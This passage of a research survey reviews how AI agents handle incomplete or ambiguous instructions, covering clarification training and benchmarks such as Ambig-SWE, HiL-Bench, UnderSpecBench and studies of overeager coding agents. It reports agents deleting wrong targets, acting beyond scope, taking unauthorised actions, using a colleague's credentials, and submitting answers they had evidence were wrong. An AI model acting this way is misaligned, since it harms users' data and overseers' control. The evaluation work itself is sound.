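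The gain of 3.7 percentage points gives the 50 airline tasks as much total weight as the 115 retail tasks. If every task counts equally, the gain is about 2.6 points, or four more tasks out of 165. Even the 3.7-point gain is only about three points per question. If success is worth 100, such questions are worth asking only when each costs less than about 3, well below the cost of 20 used above.

The weakest agents failed mostly for reasons other than missing information. The agent based on Qwen3-8B normally succeeded in 15.4% of tasks, and in 18.0% when the user explained everything in the first message. The trained clarifier raised its success rate to 17.8%, almost as high, but the agent still failed most tasks. The clarifier's benefit was also limited because the agents could already talk to the user without it.

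### CIGAsk

The clarifier works alongside another agent. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, in which a single model learns both to ask and to answer. It may ask a simulated user up to three questions about a query before answering. In the main tests, the queries are about financial tables, and some leave out a detail such as the year.

The training reward has three parts:

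- a score from 0 to 1 for how far the words of the final answer overlap with those of the correct one;
- for each question, a reward for how much the user's reply raises the likelihood of the correct answer;
- a bonus of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query, and a penalty of 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one.

Li and colleagues reward each question by how much the user's reply increases the log-likelihood of the correct answer. A fixed copy of the model calculates this reward. When they used the model being trained instead, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

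In one example, the user asks for an "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table covers both 2018 and 2019. The original model, prompted to seek clarification, asked for more context. The user rephrased the query, and the model answered wrongly. The trained model asked which period the user meant, was told the end of 2019, and gave the right figure.

The next table shows what each part of the reward contributes for the 7-billion-parameter model.

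| Training | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| No reward for useful replies | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| No bonus or penalty for asking | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| No training, free to ask | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |

The bonus and penalty mainly teach the model when to ask, and the reward for useful replies makes its questions more helpful. Without the bonus and penalty, the model asked less and wrote faulty questions more often, for example by making up the user's reply.

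On typical queries, most of the fully trained model's questions would still be unnecessary. About 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so out of 100 queries, the model would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. The same training led to far fewer unnecessary questions with another model, Gemma-2-9B, which asked for clarification on about 81% of ambiguous queries and only 3% of clear ones, with an answer score of 0.774.

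Li and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance. The answer score fell to about 0.70 when they made the bonus either smaller or larger, which suggests that the result is sensitive to the bonus size or varies a lot between training runs.

### Known answers and cooperative users

Both methods need someone to write down the right answer before training. Deng, Li and colleagues use the user's true goal, and Li and colleagues use the correct answer and a label for whether the query is ambiguous. Neither system needs this information after training, but it is hard to produce for a request like "Write something useful about March sales", which has many acceptable results.

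Neither reward depends on how serious a mistake would be or how busy the user is. CIGAsk penalizes every needless question equally, and the clarifier's reward doesn't penalize asking at all. Both rewards therefore train models to ask informative questions, which are not always valuable, as the spreadsheet example shows.

Both also rely on simulated users who know what they want and answer when asked. When Li and colleagues used a weaker model as the user, its replies matched the intended meaning in only one of the eight cases they checked. The model trained with this simulated user scored 0.677 and asked about only 46% of ambiguous queries. When 19 real people played the user in Tang and colleagues' planning tasks, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. Training with cooperative users could therefore teach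 an agent to overestimate how likely it is to get a useful answer.

The evidence that CIGAsk works comes only from answering queries, where the model can ask everything before it commits to anything. In longer tasks, the timing of a question matters too. In one airline task, a customer wanted a cabin upgrade for up to $600, but it was unclear whether this limit covered the upgrade alone or the whole trip. The agent bought the upgrade before the clarifier asked about this. The price turned out to be acceptable, but the agent had broken the airline's rule that the customer must confirm first. This clarifier can act only after a tool call, so its question comes too late when the call can't be undone.

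## Experiments in which the agent can ask

Huang and colleagues had to estimate what replies would have achieved, because nobody answered their agents' questions. Other researchers let a simulated user supply the answers, and compare success on the complete task, on the incomplete task, and on the incomplete task with questions allowed. The three success rates $S$ show how much of the loss the questions recover:

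$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{S_{\text{ask}}-S_{\text{incomplete}}}{S_{\text{complete}}-S_{\text{incomplete}}}.$$

If missing information lowers an agent's success rate from 80% to 30% and asking questions raises it to 60%, the agent has recovered 30 of the 50 lost percentage points, or 60% of the loss. It has reached 75% of its success rate with complete instructions (60 out of 80). Papers use both figures, and the second makes the recovery look larger.

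Asking helps only if the agent notices that information is missing, asks for the right information and uses the answer. A success rate alone doesn't show which of these steps failed. Some experiments don't test the first step, because the agent learns from the prompt that information is missing.

### Coding tasks cut down to a summary

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; published at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026) used 500 real issues (fault reports and feature requests) from Python projects, each with tests that check the fix. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a short summary, under instructions to make it too abstract for a coding agent to solve. The summaries left out most code snippets and error messages and kept about 18% of the original words.

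A second copy of GPT-4o played the user. It had the original issue, the developers' discussion of it and the names of the files to change, and it answered "I don't have that information" to any question these didn't cover. Agents given the complete issue did not get the file names, so an agent that asked questions could learn something they were not told.

In the main comparison, the prompt told agents that details were missing and that they should ask for them. The results therefore measure how well agents ask questions and use the answers, but not whether they notice on their own that details are missing.

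| Model | Issues solved with questions | Share of complete-issue performance | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 89% | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 55% | – | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 40% | up to 80% | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28% | up to 80% | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7% | 59% | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 54% | 2.6 |

The success rates in the table combine the paper's separate figures for issues where the agent asked for file locations and issues where it didn't. Another passage gives only 41.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 46% for Qwen 3 Coder, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

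Every model did better when it could ask questions than when it couldn't, but worse than when it had the complete issue. Vijayvargiya and colleagues report gains of up to 74% over runs without interaction. This figure must be relative, not in percentage points, because no model solved more than about 62% of the issues when it could ask questions. A rise from 23% to 40%, for example, would be a relative gain of 74%.

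Some agents solved issues without the missing details. In one case, Qwen 3 Coder recalled web standards and correctly guessed how a program should read two-digit years. Such successes could come from skill or from memory of the repair. Trinh and colleagues avoided this set of issues because leading models have memorised many of its problems. An agent that remembers the repair needs the description less, so memorisation would make both the missing details and the questions look less important than they are.

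### Omissions sorted by trial runs

The summaries in *Ambig-SWE* leave out almost everything, whereas Pu and colleagues remove only one or two details per task and then check whether the omission matters.

A model first splits the request into details and scores each one 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (how much damage a wrong value would do) and guessability (how easily the agent could recover the right one). The priority for removing a detail is criticality × (1 − guessability). The name of an output file gets the top priority of 1 if a wrong name would make the task fail and nobody could guess the right one. An input file that the agent could find by listing the folder gets 0.5.

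Agents then attempt the shortened tasks, and their results determine whether each omission is classed as outcome-critical, divergent or benign. For office tasks in a simulated software company, 146 of 233 candidates had outcome-critical omissions, 54 had divergent ones and 15 had benign ones. Pu and colleagues dropped the other 18, which had become different tasks.

Pu and colleagues also tried replacing details with vague wording, such as "the file", instead of deleting them. An agent based on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 30% of the candidates when details were deleted, and on 19% when they were vague. In AM-Bench, by contrast, missing information hurt performance more than vague wording did. Pu and colleagues suggest that agents confidently guess what a phrase like "the file" means, whereas a missing detail might have prompted them to ask.

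The published set has 285 variants: 100 from MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of tools from many services; 100 from SWE-Bench Pro, which tests code repair; and 85 from TheAgentCompany, the simulated software company. The next table covers the MCP-Atlas variants. A variant counts as a success if the agent succeeds in at least one of three runs, and the last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts.

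| Model | Complete | Incomplete | Incomplete, can ask | Share of loss recovered | Questions per extra task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 58% | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 55% | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 48% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 67% | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 43% | 7 |

Three models score 100% on the complete tasks because Pu and colleagues chose only tasks that all three had solved at least once. In three fresh attempts, the models would probably fail a few of these tasks, so the table slightly overstates the loss.

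Asking questions helped most where the trial runs had shown that the omission mattered. On the 50 outcome-critical variants, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 14% to 76% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 14% to 70%. On the 20 benign ones, every model already succeeded at least 90% of the time, and questions made little difference.

GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 280 of its 300 runs and still failed about a quarter of the outcome-critical tasks, even though it had solved all of them with complete information. So real replies would probably have recovered less in AM-Bench than Huang and colleagues estimated.

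On the other two sets, asking questions recovered less of the lost performance. Average success in TheAgentCompany was 66% with complete tasks, 30% with incomplete ones, and 37% with incomplete ones when agents could ask questions. On SWE-Bench Pro, being able to ask raised GPT-5.2 from 69% to 91%, but the other three models gained four points or less and rarely asked. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question there, yet its score for partial progress was seven points higher when the question tool was available. Changes of that size can therefore occur even when a model asks nothing, so small gains on SWE-Bench Pro are weak evidence that questions help.

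### Telling the agent that questions are costly

Pu and colleagues also divide the gain in percentage points by the number of questions asked. On MCP-Atlas, where one percentage point is one task, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each solved 32 more tasks by asking questions, but GPT-5.2 asked about 480 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186.

This measure favours agents that rarely ask. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question in TheAgentCompany, but asking raised the share of tasks it solved by only 4.8 points. Three of the other four models gained more. A user who cares about the result might prefer an agent that asks more.

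To see whether agents consider how much their questions burden the user, Pu and colleagues added a sentence or two about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions. In one version, the user was a supervisor sitting beside the agent, waiting to answer. In another, the user was a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. The simulated user answered questions in every version. The table shows the gain in partial-progress score over runs without questions.

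| User described as | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Busy but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points |

The agent asked 62 more questions when it had no description of the user than when the user was described as an executive, and it gained 6.6 more points. When the user was described as a supervisor, it asked another 80 questions but gained only 2.3 more points. So the agent left out some useful questions with the executive, and most of the extra questions it asked the supervisor achieved little.

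The agent also asked more questions when the omission was outcome-critical (about 0.99 per run, to the supervisor) than when it was benign (0.22, to the executive). It had no figures for the downside of asking or the value of success, which the rule for when to ask would require. The experiment shows that one model adjusts how often it asks in the right direction, but not whether it asks the right number of questions.

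### Noticing the gap

In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents either the complete issue or the summary, without saying which, and let them decide whether to ask. The researchers told agents in a neutral prompt that they could ask if anything was unclear, and in a stronger one that their success depended on having all the details.

| Model | Asked about summaries: neutral prompt | Strong prompt | Asked about complete issues: neutral prompt | Strong prompt |
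|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 82% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 90% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 34% | 0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 6% | 30% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 94% | 46% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly whether to ask 89% of the time with the strong prompt, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did so 84% of the time with a medium-strength prompt. Encouragement made Llama 3.1 ask more often, but it asked about complete issues as often as about summaries. DeepSeek-V2 asked less when encouraged to ask more, and nobody has explained why.

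This test should have been easy, since a few abstract sentences look nothing like a full issue with code and error messages. But only questions asked in the first three turns count, so an agent that reads the code first and asks later is scored as having missed the gap, even though reading first avoids needless questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues themselves praise the Claude Sonnet models for exploring the code and then asking only for what they couldn't find.

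Many gaps in the instructions become visible only after the agent has started. Trinh and colleagues built HiL-Bench around such gaps, which they call blockers. Half of its 300 tasks are code repairs, and the other half are questions that the agent must answer by writing an SQL database query. People inserted three to five blockers into each task, 1,131 in total. Of these, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions.

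For example, a request might mention "quick pit stops" when the database doesn't define "quick". The agent has to check the database to find out that the definition is missing. When Trinh and colleagues took away Claude Opus 4.6's access to the database, it asked about only 11% of the blockers in the SQL tasks, compared with 63% when it had access.

### Asking for the right thing

HiL-Bench uses a strict simulated user. A language model compares each of the agent's questions with a list of the task's blockers. It returns a prewritten answer if the question targets one of them and "irrelevant question" if not. A question that covers two blockers gets an answer to at most one, whereas a real colleague would probably answer both.

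Trinh and colleagues score the questions on precision, the share of questions that target a blocker, and recall, the share of blockers that the agent resolves. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. An agent that resolves four of five blockers with 50 questions has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

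| Task | Model | Success, complete | Success, can ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% | 62% | 4.5 |
| SQL | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% | 53% | 6.6 |
| SQL | GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% | 29% | 1.7 |
| SQL | GPT-5.3 Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% | 19% | 1.0 |
| Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% | 28% | 4.7 |
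| Code | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% | 42% | 2.7 |
| Code | GPT-5.4 Pro | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% | 38% | 1.8 |
| Code | GPT-5.3 Codex | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% | 36% | 1.5 |

A task again counts as solved if at least one of three runs succeeds. Without the question tool, the success rate was close to zero because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without help.

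These losses are much larger than those in LHAW, partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to succeed. Suppose an agent resolves each of four blockers 62% of the time, independently. It would resolve all four in 0.62⁴, or about 15%, of runs, and would do so at least once in three runs about 38% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on the SQL tasks is also about 38%. The GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task on average, and since each question resolves at most one blocker, they could rarely have resolved every blocker.

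The independence assumption doesn't hold for every model. For GPT-5.4 Pro on the SQL tasks, the same calculation gives a success rate below 1%, but the model's actual rate was 17%. Its useful questions were probably concentrated in a minority of tasks.

Ask-F1 is a poor guide to which model succeeds most often. On the code tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 and the highest success rate. Ask-F1 includes precision, which measures the burden on the user, and an agent can ask a dozen irrelevant questions and still solve the task. Trinh and colleagues argue that the quality of questions determines the outcome, and on the SQL tasks Ask-F1 and success rate do rise together.

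Newer models may do much better. The current leaderboard from Scale Labs, the research group that published both LHAW and HiL-Bench, lists Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7, MuseSpark 1.3 at 66.9 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3. Its overview doesn't identify the measure, so these scores can't safely be compared directly with the paper's table. All three are still higher than any success or Ask-F1 score the four older models achieved in the paper when they had to ask.

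### Using the answer

An agent can ask a good question and then fail to use the answer. In *Ambig-SWE*, Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which file to change, received the answer and then searched the code for the file anyway. It solved 52% of the issues where it learned the location and 55% of the others. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the issues where it learned the location and 38% of the others. The agents chose when to ask, so the two groups of issues may differ in difficulty, and the gap could overstate or understate how much knowing the location helped.

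Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 obtained almost the same amount of information from the user, by a measure based on how much the replies changed the meaning of the task description. Sonnet solved 40% of the issues and Haiku 27%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that models differ in how well they use the information they obtain. But Sonnet may simply be better at programming, since the two models' solve rates were a similar fraction of their solve rates on complete issues.

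An agent can also notice that something is wrong and still not ask for help. Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify failed runs on the SQL tasks. One category covered runs in which the agent pursued the wrong aim or submitted a result it had reason to distrust. Claude Opus 4.6 had 20 such failures with the question tool available, and in eight of them it submitted its answer despite having clear evidence that the answer was wrong. Eight cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

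### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues trained the model Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. They gave it a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a new blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the task, they gave it a reward equal to the share of blockers it had resolved.

The reward doesn't depend on whether the model completes the task. It also tolerates many irrelevant questions. In a task with four blockers, a question that resolves one earns 0.3 immediately and 0.25 at the end. If $p$ is the chance that a question does so, asking pays when

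$$0.55\,p-0.1\,(1-p)>0,$$

which is true whenever $p$ is above about 15%. A user who would accept one useful question in six might be happy with that balance, while Pu and colleagues' busy executive would not.

The researchers trained the model on 120 tasks of one kind and tested it on 30 others. Its precision, recall and success rate all improved. A model trained only on SQL tasks also asked better questions on code tasks, and vice versa. This suggests that the model learned something more general than which facts SQL tasks tend to omit. However, the blockers in both sets follow the same rules, and the same simulated user judges the questions, so the model may partly have learned how HiL-Bench works. With only 30 test tasks, one extra success raises the success rate by more than three percentage points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

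### Requests that are wrong as well as incomplete

*DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated users' mistakes by altering requests in four ways: obscuring the user's intention, adding a false premise, removing or cluttering the values the agent needed, or making the wording ambiguous. Agents could ask for a value, offer a choice between interpretations, propose an alternative, ask for confirmation or report an obstacle.

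The next table gives average success on operating-system and database tasks for six of the seven models. It leaves out GPT-5.2 because the paper gives two conflicting sets of scores for that model in the condition without questions.

| Fault in the request | No questions | With questions | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values missing or cluttered | 40% | 59% | 45% |
| Ambiguous wording | 45% | 60% | 40% |
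| False premise | 49% | 58% | 28% |
| Unclear intention | 47% | 57% | 26% |

The same models succeeded on 83% of the original requests. Asking questions helped most when a value was missing, perhaps because the agent could tell exactly what to ask for. A false premise is harder to catch, since the agent has to doubt something the user said.

On tasks that used online services through APIs (interfaces that let programs call a service), the option to ask made agents less successful. With ambiguous wording, average success fell by about 25 points. Bao and colleagues read the logs and found two causes. Some agents stopped following the strict format for tool calls once they could talk to the user, so their calls failed. Others gave up after an ordinary technical error. Neither problem has much to do with the value of the missing information, and a harness that corrected badly formatted calls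 might remove much of the loss.

An agent may discover that a request contains a mistake only when a tool call fails. In one task from *AppWorld-UL* (2026), the user asks the agent to forward an email to an address that doesn't exist, and the email service returns an error. If the agent reports the problem, the simulated user gives it the correct address. In another task, the user wants to send a workout note, but there are two, a plan and a motivational note, so the agent has to ask which one to send. The simulated user has a prepared reply for each problem, and a program checks whether the right content reached the right person.

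*AppWorld-UL* has 306 such tasks in nine simulated apps. Some require the agent to ask for confirmation before it acts, so the benchmark covers questions about permission as well as facts. In one of these, the user's brother has sent money for some purchases, but the amount doesn't match their total price. The agent has all the information it needs to place the order, but it should check with the user first.

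### Why the studies disagree about which models ask too much

All of these experiments found agents that missed gaps, and several also found agents that asked needlessly. The results differ on which models miss gaps and which ask too much. GPT-5.2 asked the most questions on every set in LHAW, while the two GPT models in HiL-Bench asked the fewest. The two benchmarks used different model versions and different kinds of tasks. LHAW removes details from the request, where an agent can see the gap at once, while most HiL-Bench blockers appear only during the work.

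The same model can also ask far more often on some kinds of task than on others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in more than half of its runs on MCP-Atlas and in 11% of its runs on SWE-Bench Pro. Trinh and colleagues describe poor help-seeking as a flaw in the model, with a stable pattern for each model family. The failures they classified partly support this, but how often a model asks depends so much on the task that neither "GPT models over-ask" nor "GPT models under-ask" is a safe generalisation.

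Agents seem less likely to ask questions when the task is coding. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had to add a compulsory question phase for Qwen 3 Coder because it started the repair without asking questions, even when prompted to seek details. They suspect it had learned a fixed routine for this kind of test, in which nobody is usually available to answer.

The harness can affect the results. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) describes a team of agents in which detecting missing information and writing code are separate jobs. On another incomplete version of the 500 issues, it reports a success rate of 69.4% for the team and 61.2% for the comparison setup. If both figures cover all 500 issues, the team resolved 41 more. The team also asked fewer questions on simple issues than on complex ones.

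More structure in the prompt doesn't always help. Pu and colleagues tried four prompting methods with GPT-5.2 in TheAgentCompany. An agent that had to write a plan asked questions in 80% of runs, compared with 73% for the simplest method, but gained slightly less from the answers (6.0 points compared with 6.5).

### A user who always knows the answer

Most of these experiments remove a fact from a complete request, so the simulated user always knows it. A real manager who asks for a summary of "top customers" may have no definition in mind until the agent asks, and may then give one that turns out to be wrong.

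Unhelpful replies have a larger effect when the instructions have more gaps. If the user could answer only 80% of the questions from the agent that resolves each of four blockers 62% of the time, its chance of resolving each blocker would fall to about 50%, and its chance of resolving all four in a single run would fall from 15% to 6%.

Bao and colleagues varied how the simulated user behaved. Agents succeeded in about 67% of tasks when the user was logical and precise, and in 57% when the user avoided giving details. The drop was large for some strong models, such as Qwen3, which fell from 75% to 54%. The test did not include Claude models. Even the evasive user had a definite goal, while the 19 people in Tang and colleagues' planning tasks often failed to convey what they wanted.

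None of these experiments measures what happens when the user takes two hours to answer. By then, the agent may have guessed and finished the task, or the files may have changed. The scores also don't account for the user's time, so an agent that asks 15 questions for each extra task it solves can score as well as one that asks six.

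## Wrong guesses and actions nobody authorised

When an agent lacks information it needs, a wrong guess is often more harmful than a failed task. Agents in the login experiment almost never triggered a flaw without help, but those failures only wasted time and left a flaw unconfirmed. An agent that guesses may delete the wrong file or use access it was not authorised to use, and then report that the job is done.

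Someone who checks only the result can miss actions nobody authorised. When the instructions left out the limits, agents in AM-Bench finished their tasks as often as usual, but they broke a limit in every task they finished. *μ-Bench* (2026) tests voice agents that serve several people in one conversation. In 22% to 72% of the episodes with tools, the agent took an action that conflicted with what the speaker wanted or had the authority to order. Of the episodes with exactly one such action, 39% to 62% still counted as successes.

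### Values the agent makes up

To call a tool, an agent must fill in compulsory fields, called arguments, such as the place for a weather forecast or the time for an alarm. If a user asks about today's weather without naming a place, the agent can ask for one or make one up. A call with a made-up place runs without an error and returns a real forecast, possibly for the wrong city.

In *Learning to Ask* (2024, published at EMNLP 2025), Wang, Shi and colleagues studied how often this happens. Ten volunteers wrote 1,000 instructions for 100 online services. Of the faulty instructions, 56% lacked a required detail, 17% contained a wrong one, 15% asked for something the tools couldn't do, and 11% could be read in more than one way.

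The researchers then put the same four faults into 200 clear instructions to make a benchmark called NoisyToolBench. A program plays the user and supplies the missing detail if the agent's question is close enough in meaning to the expected one. The researchers ran each model with a standard step-by-step prompt and again with an added instruction to check the request before each call and ask about anything missing or wrong.

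The table shows the results for instructions that lack a required detail, without and with the added instruction.

| Model | Asked the right question | Made the right calls | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% → 90% | 48% → 58% | 34% → 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% → 54% | 26% → 50% | 20% → 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44% → 70% | 40% → 52% | 20% → 36% |
| o3-mini | 0% → 78% | 16% → 54% | 16% → 52% |
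| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% → 80% | 22% → 52% | 16% → 34% |
| **Average of all eight models** | **38% → 78%** | **32% → 52%** | **21% → 38%** |

The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, almost never asked unless the prompt told them to. o3-mini still made the correct tool calls 16% of the time, presumably by guessing well. The rest of the time, it either called a tool with a wrong value or didn't make the calls it needed.

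Wang and colleagues say language models invent values because they learn by predicting the next token. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same models asked questions roughly twice as often after a change to the prompt. Tools that require a value and prompts with no mention of asking probably contribute too.

This was an easy test of the added instruction, because every request had a fault and the prompt described the kinds of fault and gave examples. On 200 clear requests, though, the instruction did little harm. GPT-4o's score fell from 54% to 51%, DeepSeek-V3's stayed at 64%, and the other two models tested gained four points each. All these models are old now, so the results are better evidence that a prompt can change how often agents invent values than of how often current agents do so.

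### Wrong targets in live systems

An agent that guesses the target of a "delete" command can destroy someone's work. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, which tests this risk in DevOps (building, releasing and running software). It has 69 tasks, such as deleting an old test package, restarting a service or silencing an alert. The researchers based each task on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. The tasks that involve destroying data, for example, draw on GitLab's accidental deletion of a production database in 2017.

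Each task has 32 versions of the same request, which differ in three ways:

- how clearly the user states the action (four levels);
- how precisely the user identifies the target (four levels);
- whether the action affects a contained system or a shared one where mistakes spread and can't be undone (two levels).

The files, tools and correct action stay the same in all 32 versions. The following wordings are illustrative examples, not quotations from the benchmark. Suppose Alex has three old test branches (separate lines of work in a code repository) and the user wants to delete the one called login-test.

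| What is vague | Request |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "Delete Alex's branch login-test in the practice repository." |
| Target, slightly | "Delete Alex's old test branch in the practice repository." |
| Target, completely | "Delete the old one in the practice repository." |
| Action | "Can you deal with Alex's branch login-test in the practice repository?" |
| Nothing, but a mistake would spread | "Delete Alex's branch login-test in the repository that runs the live shop." |
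| Action and target | "Can you deal with the old one before tonight's release?" |

A program checks what changed during the run against a list of what should change and a list of what must not. If the agent deleted only login-test, the run is a safe success. If it deleted another of Alex's branches instead, it acted on the wrong target. If it deleted all three, it did what the user wanted but went out of scope, because its command was broader than necessary.

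The researchers tested three models in three harnesses, with the usual confirmation steps turned off. The table gives percentages of all runs. "Overstepped" means wrong target, out of scope or both.

| Harness | Model | Safe success | Wrong target | Out of scope | Overstepped | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| OpenCode | Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
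| OpenCode | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Codex | Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

The paper's abstract gives the overstep rate as 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but the table shows that this counts only runs in which the agent acted. The agent overstepped in 27% to 46% of all runs. In every row of the table, at least 84% of the wrong-target runs were also out of scope, so the benchmark hardly separates the two kinds of overstep.

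DeepSeek-V4 had the most safe successes and the most oversteps, because it acted in 83% of runs while the other models acted in about half. It overstepped in 56% of the runs in which it acted, about the same rate as most of the others. It would rank first if models were ranked by completed tasks.

### A vague target does the most damage

The next table covers only runs in which the agent acted. It combines all five setups and compares the clearest level with the vaguest, or the contained system with the shared one.

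| What changes | Safe success | Wrong target | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, named to vaguest | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Action, stated to vaguest | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| System, contained to shared | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Agents could often work out a vague action when the target was clear, since there are few things one would do with an old branch. When the target was vague, they picked something plausible from the files and acted on it. The fall from 68% to 9% is striking, but the exact ratio between the two effects means little, because four levels of vagueness about a target may not remove as much information as four levels about an action.

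At the vaguest level, several objects fit the request, and an agent that acts can only guess which one the user means. Whether it acts at all is therefore a fairer measure than whether it chooses correctly. Agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 acted in about 65% of runs when the request named the target and in less than 40% at the vaguest level. With DeepSeek-V4, the rate barely changed, from 83% to 81%.

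Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but the increase was less steady when the action became vaguer. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, the rate of asking rose from 30% to 34% to 63% as the action became vaguer, then fell to 50% at the vaguest level. The researchers suggest that a vague target gives the agent a concrete question to ask, such as which of three branches to delete, while a vague action doesn't make clear what to ask.

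Agents acted almost as often on shared systems, where they could do more damage, as on contained ones (64.0% of runs against 65.5%). Some of this is reasonable, because an agent should carry out a clear order on a shared system too. Only the wording changed, so an agent that inspected the files saw the same small test system in both cases and may have discounted the warning. But a careful agent would have acted less often on vague requests when the system was shared, and this should have lowered the combined rate for clear and vague requests by more than 1.5 points.

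The kind of system mattered much more. Agents went out of scope in 14% to 38% of runs when the task changed a single object, such as a branch or a package. The rate was 60% for deployment and traffic control and 77% for infrastructure and monitoring, where one setting can affect many services. The researchers warn that the 77% figure comes from only three tasks, although their list has seven tasks in that category.

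### A harness that encourages questions

The researchers advise people to choose a harness with a built-in way to ask the user, because Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in Codex and only 11% in OpenCode. But the model overstepped equally often in both harnesses (about 32%), and it had fewer safe successes in Codex (16%) than in OpenCode (25%). The extra questions therefore replaced correct actions and dry runs (reports of what the agent would do) rather than oversteps.

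Nobody answered these questions, so some of the failed tasks might have succeeded with a reply. But making it easy to ask doesn't seem to be enough to stop an agent that hasn't identified a need to ask. Naming the exact target takes little effort and addresses the largest cause of damage. For shared systems, the researchers recommend requiring a person's approval and, as a last defence, having the operating system block dangerous commands independently of the agent.

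### When only the limits are missing

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested how coding agents behave when their instructions leave out the limits on what they may do. Unlike AM-Bench, it did not invite agents to break those limits. It gave them harmless tasks and counted actions that the request did not authorise, such as deleting unrelated files or reading sensitive ones. Each task came in two versions, one that stated what the agent was allowed to do and one that did not.

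When Qu and colleagues removed the statement, the rate of unauthorised actions in Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The published significance test is consistent with 13 of 76 tasks changing for the worse and none for the better, a result very unlikely to be due to chance. The rate rose by 12 to 17 percentage points on every model they compared across the two versions.

So on most tasks, agents stayed within reasonable limits that nobody had stated, a much milder result than AM-Bench's. It also means that a perfect score on a safety test that states the limits in the prompt may reveal little about an agent's judgement when the user forgets to mention them.

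### Credentials the agent was not given

An agent that lacks a login may find someone else's, such as the colleague's session token in the first section. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a test of this. A developer asks the agent to submit code for review, the server rejects the agent's credential, and the agent can access a colleague's working token. The audit checks whether the agent acts under the colleague's identity.

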